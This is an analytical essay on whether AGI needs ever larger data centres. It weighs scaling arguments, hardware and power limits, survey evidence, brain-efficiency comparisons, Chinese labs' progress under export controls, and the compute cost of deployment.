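The slowdown hadn't arrived by late 2026. The four largest spenders had raised their budgets sharply, and the world's computing capacity was still growing rapidly. Epoch AI had expected companies to wait for returns, but they signed trillions of dollars of contracts before the revenue came in. They may have feared falling behind, because a company that waits to see whether its last data centre paid off gives its rivals a head start of several years. Lenders, however, seem to be behaving as predicted, and builders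 that rely on them may have to slow down first.

Power is the most visible physical limit. At least 47 large American data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures that Parekh cites. Utility regulators are refusing some grid connections unless the developer brings its own supply, and more than 1,000 communities have tried to restrict AI infrastructure. Analysts at Bernstein think only about 35% of the planned American capacity is credible. Developers often apply in several places for a project they will build once, so this doesn't mean 65% of the demand will go unmet.

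Two projects by the cloud company Nscale show how a late grid connection becomes a financial problem. Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre, where the grid isn't expected to supply enough power until the 2030s. Anthropic can leave a $45 billion deal with Nscale if a site in West Virginia is late. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running and planned to have nearly 500,000.

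The limit on chip production takes longer to lift, even with more money. Epoch AI calculates that a $300 billion investment might need tens or hundreds of millions of processors, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024. TSMC can upgrade existing factories in about two years, most of it spent waiting for equipment from the Dutch company ASML. A new leading-edge processor factory funded today would produce its first chips in about 2031. Memory is currently scarcer than processors.

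## Whether AGI needs ever larger infrastructure

Someone who says that AGI needs more data centres may mean any of four things:

- Sufficiency: present methods would reach AGI if developers gave them enough compute.
- Necessity: nobody can create AGI without computing on roughly the scale that the leading companies have today.
- Growth: today's clusters are too small, and have to keep growing until AGI arrives.
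- Deployment: running AGI for hundreds of millions of people takes a great deal of hardware, whatever it took to create.

The growth claim implies the necessity claim, but otherwise a person can accept one claim and reject another. If brute force is enough to reach AGI but a cleverer method could do it on a small cluster, sufficiency is true and necessity is false. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can still expect today's assistants to fill every data centre under construction. Kokotajlo, who expects AI to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, can accept that large clusters were needed to get this far and deny that they have to keep growing.

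### Whether scale alone is enough

The best-known argument for sufficiency is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, recalled how researchers had built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. These programs improved for a while, but simpler ones that used search or learning and far more computation overtook them. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a 2017 document on what he called the "big blob of compute". He argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs, such as the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scales. He still held this view in 2026, and counted reinforcement learning as another training goal that scales. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026) quotes his remark that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggests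 AGI by 2026 or 2027.

This record is a good reason to doubt claims that a particular task is beyond larger models. But Sutton's lesson is about which kinds of method work best in the long run, and it doesn't imply that scaling the current method will lead to AGI. Chess programs won by searching more positions, but no amount of extra search would have taught them to translate French. Sutton argued in 2025 that language models are a dead end because they learn by imitating people and not from the results of their own actions.

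Ilya Sutskever made the most influential case that scale alone is not enough in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought that research was now the bottleneck again. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". As an example, he cited Yann LeCun's point that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, and added that nobody has to score each attempt because the learner can tell when it is going badly.

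LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, thinks AI has to learn to predict the physical world, which text describes poorly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks will stay unreliable on unfamiliar problems until developers combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), Milmo reports that David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology compares scaling up the transformer to trying to reach the moon with taller ladders. Others take a middle position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AGI may need one or two big innovations. Yoshua Bengio told Milmo that progress could hit a wall, but this was unlikely.

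Part of the disagreement is over what counts as scaling. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, thanks to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Amodei can say that developers scaled up another goal. Sutskever would say that someone had a good idea about how to use compute, and he told Patel that he wouldn't call it scaling. If every successful new method counts as scaling once companies spend a lot on it, no evidence could count against the claim that scaling is enough to reach AGI. That claim is only worth arguing about if it means that AGI will arrive without another idea as important as the transformer or reasoning models.

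### What the AAAI survey asked

Sceptics often cite a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. News reports usually describe the result as the opinion of 475 AI researchers.

According to AAAI (2025), about 20% of the 475 respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and only 19% worked in corporate research, so people at the companies that train the largest models were a small minority. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% comes from about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the topic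 to answer. The survey's own chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* warns of this self-selection.

The question also covers only whether scaling current approaches would be enough to reach AGI, not whether AGI needs more compute. A researcher who thinks that AGI needs a new architecture and a cluster ten times larger would have answered "unlikely", and so would one who thinks that it will be built on a laptop. "Current AI approaches" also meant those of late 2024 or early 2025, when reasoning models were only months old.

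Some of the respondents' more specific views look less plausible now. About 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to supply at least half of what human-level reasoning requires, but large neural networks found the proofs of famous conjectures in 2026. The use of proof checkers, which are symbolic programs, in training and checking partly supports the respondents' view.

### Old objections and the models of 2026

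The experts who wrote the AAAI report also listed what they thought AI systems lacked. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Together with other common objections from 2024 and 2025, these can now be compared with what the models did:

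| Objection | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models know everything but discover nothing | Wrong in mathematics |
| Models can't carry out long plans | Largely wrong in software, where they complete about half of week-long tasks |
| Larger pretraining runs have stopped helping | Wrong, since OpenAI's loss fell faster than before |
| Models can't pick good research questions | Mostly stands |
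| Models handle the physical world badly | Mostly stands |
| Models don't learn on the job | Stands |

Patel raised the first objection, a serious one, when he asked Amodei why models with so much knowledge across so many fields didn't connect ideas and make discoveries. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how quickly this changed. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward.

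Marcus's objections are easier to test than most because he bet on them. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would complete fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task, converting written proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks close to done. Others, including mastering almost any new video game within hours, are still open, and a few, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, may be hard to judge.

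The objection that models don't learn on the job has held up best. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. An agent can write notes and read them later, but it doesn't become more skilled the way a new employee does over six months. *The AI Race*, a journal article arguing that present neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, lists among its requirements that a system remember earlier problems and solutions so that it doesn't repeat its mistakes. Sutskever considers this ability central. In a passage quoted by Kellogg (2025), he says that a human is not an AGI in the sense of knowing how to do everything, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.

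More hardware could partly make up for the lack of an efficient way for models to learn from experience. Suppose a model reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day and keeps them all in its context. After 130 working days, its history is 13 million tokens long. At the 0.33 MB per token of Llama 3 70B, the cache for this single assistant would take about 4.3 terabytes, as much memory as 22 of Google's TPU v7 chips hold. DeepSeek's compressed cache would reduce that to about five chips. No current evidence suggests that a model would use such a long history well. The alternative is to keep training a separate copy for each customer, which takes 140 GB for its weights but gives up most of the savings from serving many users at once. A method that learned efficiently from experience would therefore both reduce the demand for memory and remove an obstacle to AGI.

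### Patel's change of mind

Patel had argued for a year and a half that models could not do most jobs because they lacked this kind of learning. Until the autumn of 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thought models lacked these abilities, but he had changed his view of how they might gain them. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which models excel, because a researcher can try many ideas and measure whether each one works. A long list of settled conjectures is of limited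 use to mathematicians, who want theories that improve their understanding, but an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works, even if nobody understands it. Models that are good only at this kind of research could therefore discover how to build models that learn as people do.

One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining what to measure without letting the models game it. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how fast a model masters a new video game. The loss is a weaker example than he suggests, because OpenAI's models improved a lot while their loss hardly changed. The video-game test is better because it measures the missing ability directly, though it is slower and more expensive to run.

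Patel's position illustrates why the four claims need separating. He rejects the idea that a larger GPT-6 would be an AGI, but still expects something better than AGI by 2030. In his discussion with Erdil, Kokotajlo similarly tells Patel that limitations such as the need for so much data will disappear once AI research is fully automated. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, is less convinced. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

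### A brain on 20 watts

The human brain uses about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Because the brain has general intelligence, running general intelligence doesn't physically require a data centre.

Hennessy (2026), in *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, estimates that a data centre uses roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much power as the brain. That is only 20 to 200 kilowatts, closer to a rack or two of current AI chips than to a whole site, but it may be a fair figure for the hardware that runs one copy of a large model. Electricity isn't the main expense of running that hardware. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts costs $2 an hour. Renting the 14 or so processors that would draw that much power, including their share of cooling, costs about $28 an hour at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per processor. A machine a thousand times less energy-efficient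 than the brain could still be worth running if it did the work of a well-paid professional.

Creating intelligence is different from running it. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years of growing up, though it doesn't start from nothing. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training run would have used about 900 million kilowatt-hours on H100s, if each drew 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the building's power. That is about what 260,000 brains use in growing up. But a company can copy a trained model for every customer, whereas each child has to learn from the beginning. Spread over a billion users, the training run comes to less than one kilowatt-hour each.

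Human intelligence is also partly a product of evolution. Cotra estimated the total computation in our ancestors' nervous systems at about 10⁴¹ operations, a hundred trillion times GPT-6 Astra's. But the human genome has only about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. The weights of DeepSeek's V3, released mostly as 8-bit numbers, take up about 900 times as much. The genome can't contain much detailed knowledge, so what we inherit must be mostly a good way to build a brain that learns.

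Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a large head start in vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need. He concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period". People also learn language from far less data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Llama 3's training text was about 100,000 times as long.

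LeCun's estimate of what children see makes the gap look smaller. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of more than 100 trillion bytes. Llama 3's training text was about 60 trillion bytes. Most of what children see is repetitive, though, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason. Sutskever mentions that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case a machine that learned like a person might still need a large computer.

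The brain is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't inherently require ever larger infrastructure. It is much less useful to a company deciding what to build next year, because nobody knows how to copy the way it learns, and a company can't buy that idea as it can buy chips. Sutskever himself says companies prefer scaling because they know they will get something for the money.

Finding the idea may not take the largest cluster. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, which he considered enough because his competitors use much of their hardware to serve customers. Patel replied that people recognised the transformer's importance only as it kept working at larger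 scales, and asked how a small company would know which of 50 ideas was the next one. Sutskever agreed about the history, but thought that a very different method could be shown to work without the maximum scale. Both views are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some methods show most of their advantage only in large runs, which means a small laboratory can discover such a method but wrongly discard it.

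### Dettmers and the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that run large models on cheap hardware, accepts that scale has driven progress but argues that it is about to stop doing so. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the fact that computation is physical. A chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them, and moving them takes time and energy. According to Hennessy's slides, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1.1 picojoules, while one access to off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules.

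Dettmers argues that steady improvement in AI requires exponentially growing resources. For years, processors also improved exponentially, which masked this growth. He thinks the old kind of improvement in performance per dollar ended around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off changes, such as lower-precision numbers and faster memory. Developers can't keep halving the number of bits once they are down to four. In his view, once these changes run out, each further step in ability takes exponentially more money, and he expected scaling to continue for one or perhaps two more years. He also thinks that AI which improves itself would run into the same limits.

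The observations about hardware are largely sound. Hennessy also thinks that the easy gains from specialised chips are mostly gone, and that demand for computation grows about twice as fast as processors improve. From Google's TPU v5p to its TPU v7, peak arithmetic speed rose fivefold, but memory bandwidth rose only 2.7-fold and memory capacity doubled.

The slowdown Dettmers predicted had not appeared a year after his post. OpenAI's loss was still falling and the world's computing capacity was still growing. The latest date he gave is late 2027, so it is too early to call him wrong. But even if individual chips reach a physical limit, a company can still buy more of them. Epoch AI estimates that power and chip production leave room for far larger training runs by 2030. Until then, the main obstacles are money and construction time, which are less absolute than physical limits.

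Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* that developers leave much of their existing hardware idle, and that the models people use were trained on the smaller clusters of a year or two earlier. Both leave room for progress even if chips stop improving. A commenter on Dettmers's site asked about analog hardware, which might be orders of magnitude more efficient. In an earlier forum comment, Dettmers had argued that the brain packs computation far more densely than silicon ever will, because a chip built that way would overheat and no factory could make it reliably. If so, engineers can't copy the brain's hardware, but they might still copy how it learns.

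The disagreement is partly about how to define AGI. Dettmers includes physical work in his definition and doubts that general-purpose robots will pay for themselves. The DeepMind levels cover only non-physical tasks, so a system could reach "Expert" or "Virtuoso" on that scale and still not meet his definition.

Ramez Naam makes a related argument that doesn't depend on a physical ceiling. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, infrastructure has to keep growing or progress will slow. He wrote this in September, before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. That estimate weakens his case but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic's compute was growing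 too.

### Chinese laboratories as a test

American export controls have limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. If AGI needs ever larger infrastructure, companies with less of it should fall steadily further behind.

The best Chinese models haven't fallen far behind the American frontier. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed it by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading American ones.

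The gap may be growing. By Ivanov's figures, the best models with published weights, most of them Chinese, improved by 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. At those rates, they fall about two and a half months further behind each year. The two figures come from different samples, so the difference could be due to chance.

Better algorithms explain only part of how the Chinese companies kept up. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer seven months behind needs 55% of what the leader needed. If it falls tenfold a year, as rumoured, the developer needs 26%. In Epoch AI's partial count of large AI clusters in 2025, the United States had 75% of the total computing performance and China had 15%, a fivefold difference. A seven-month delay offsets only about a two- to fourfold disadvantage in compute, so the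 Chinese companies must have had some other help or spent a larger share of their compute on training.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, has probably helped Chinese developers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap with American models is narrowing. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

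This makes the experiment hard to interpret. Suppose that a laboratory uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a competitor reproduces most of its ability by training on its answers with 10²⁵. The competitor's result shows that an ability can be copied with less compute, but not that it could have been created with so little, since the answers came from the larger run. For the first developer to reach AGI, the relevant number is closer to the sum of both. For later developers, it may be closer to the smaller one, which would make it harder for the first to recover its costs.

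Chinese companies could also get around the chip controls by renting Nvidia processors in data centres abroad, so counting only the chips inside China underestimates the computing power they had. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, November 2026).

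If that forecast is accurate, compute has a large effect on the speed of progress. But Moonshot reportedly expects releases to slow but not stop, which fits the view that more hardware lets a developer reach a given ability sooner. The forecast is also second-hand, and comes from a company with an interest in how governments see the controls. Strict enforcement of the controls would be a cleaner experiment than the past four years have been, especially if American companies also managed to stop distillation. However, if both happened at once, nobody could tell which had slowed the Chinese companies.

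### Running AGI for everyone

The deployment claim depends least on how AGI comes about. Imagine 100 million AI workers running around the clock. With 1.4 kilowatts per processor and OpenAI's $50 billion per gigawatt, the hardware they need depends almost entirely on how many of them can share a processor:

| Processors per AI worker | Power | Cost of the data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 GW | $70 billion |
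| 0.1 | 14 GW | $700 billion |
| 1 | 140 GW | $7 trillion |
| 10 | 1,400 GW | $70 trillion |

A service running 100 million AIs would need 2 gigawatts if each used 20 watts, as the human brain does. A 70-billion-parameter model on TPU v7 processors already needs from about 0.05 processors per user with 8,000-token contexts to a whole processor per user with very long contexts. An AI that could do any office job would probably be larger and need a long memory of its work, so it could plausibly need one processor or more at first. At one processor per AI, the service would use about 370 times as many processors as GPT-6 Astra's estimated training run would need to finish in 100 days.

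Running models ten times more efficiently would save $6.3 trillion if the number of workers stayed fixed, but that number might grow. Lambert expects the Jevons argument, that greater efficiency increases total use, to hold for agents.

People who don't believe in AGI can still argue for building more infrastructure. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, told Milmo that people don't have to believe in AGI to think that generative AI will change advertising, search and software. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks that only AGI would justify investing as much as is proposed for the coming decade. They disagree about how much customers will pay for systems that fall short of AGI, which scaling laws can't predict.
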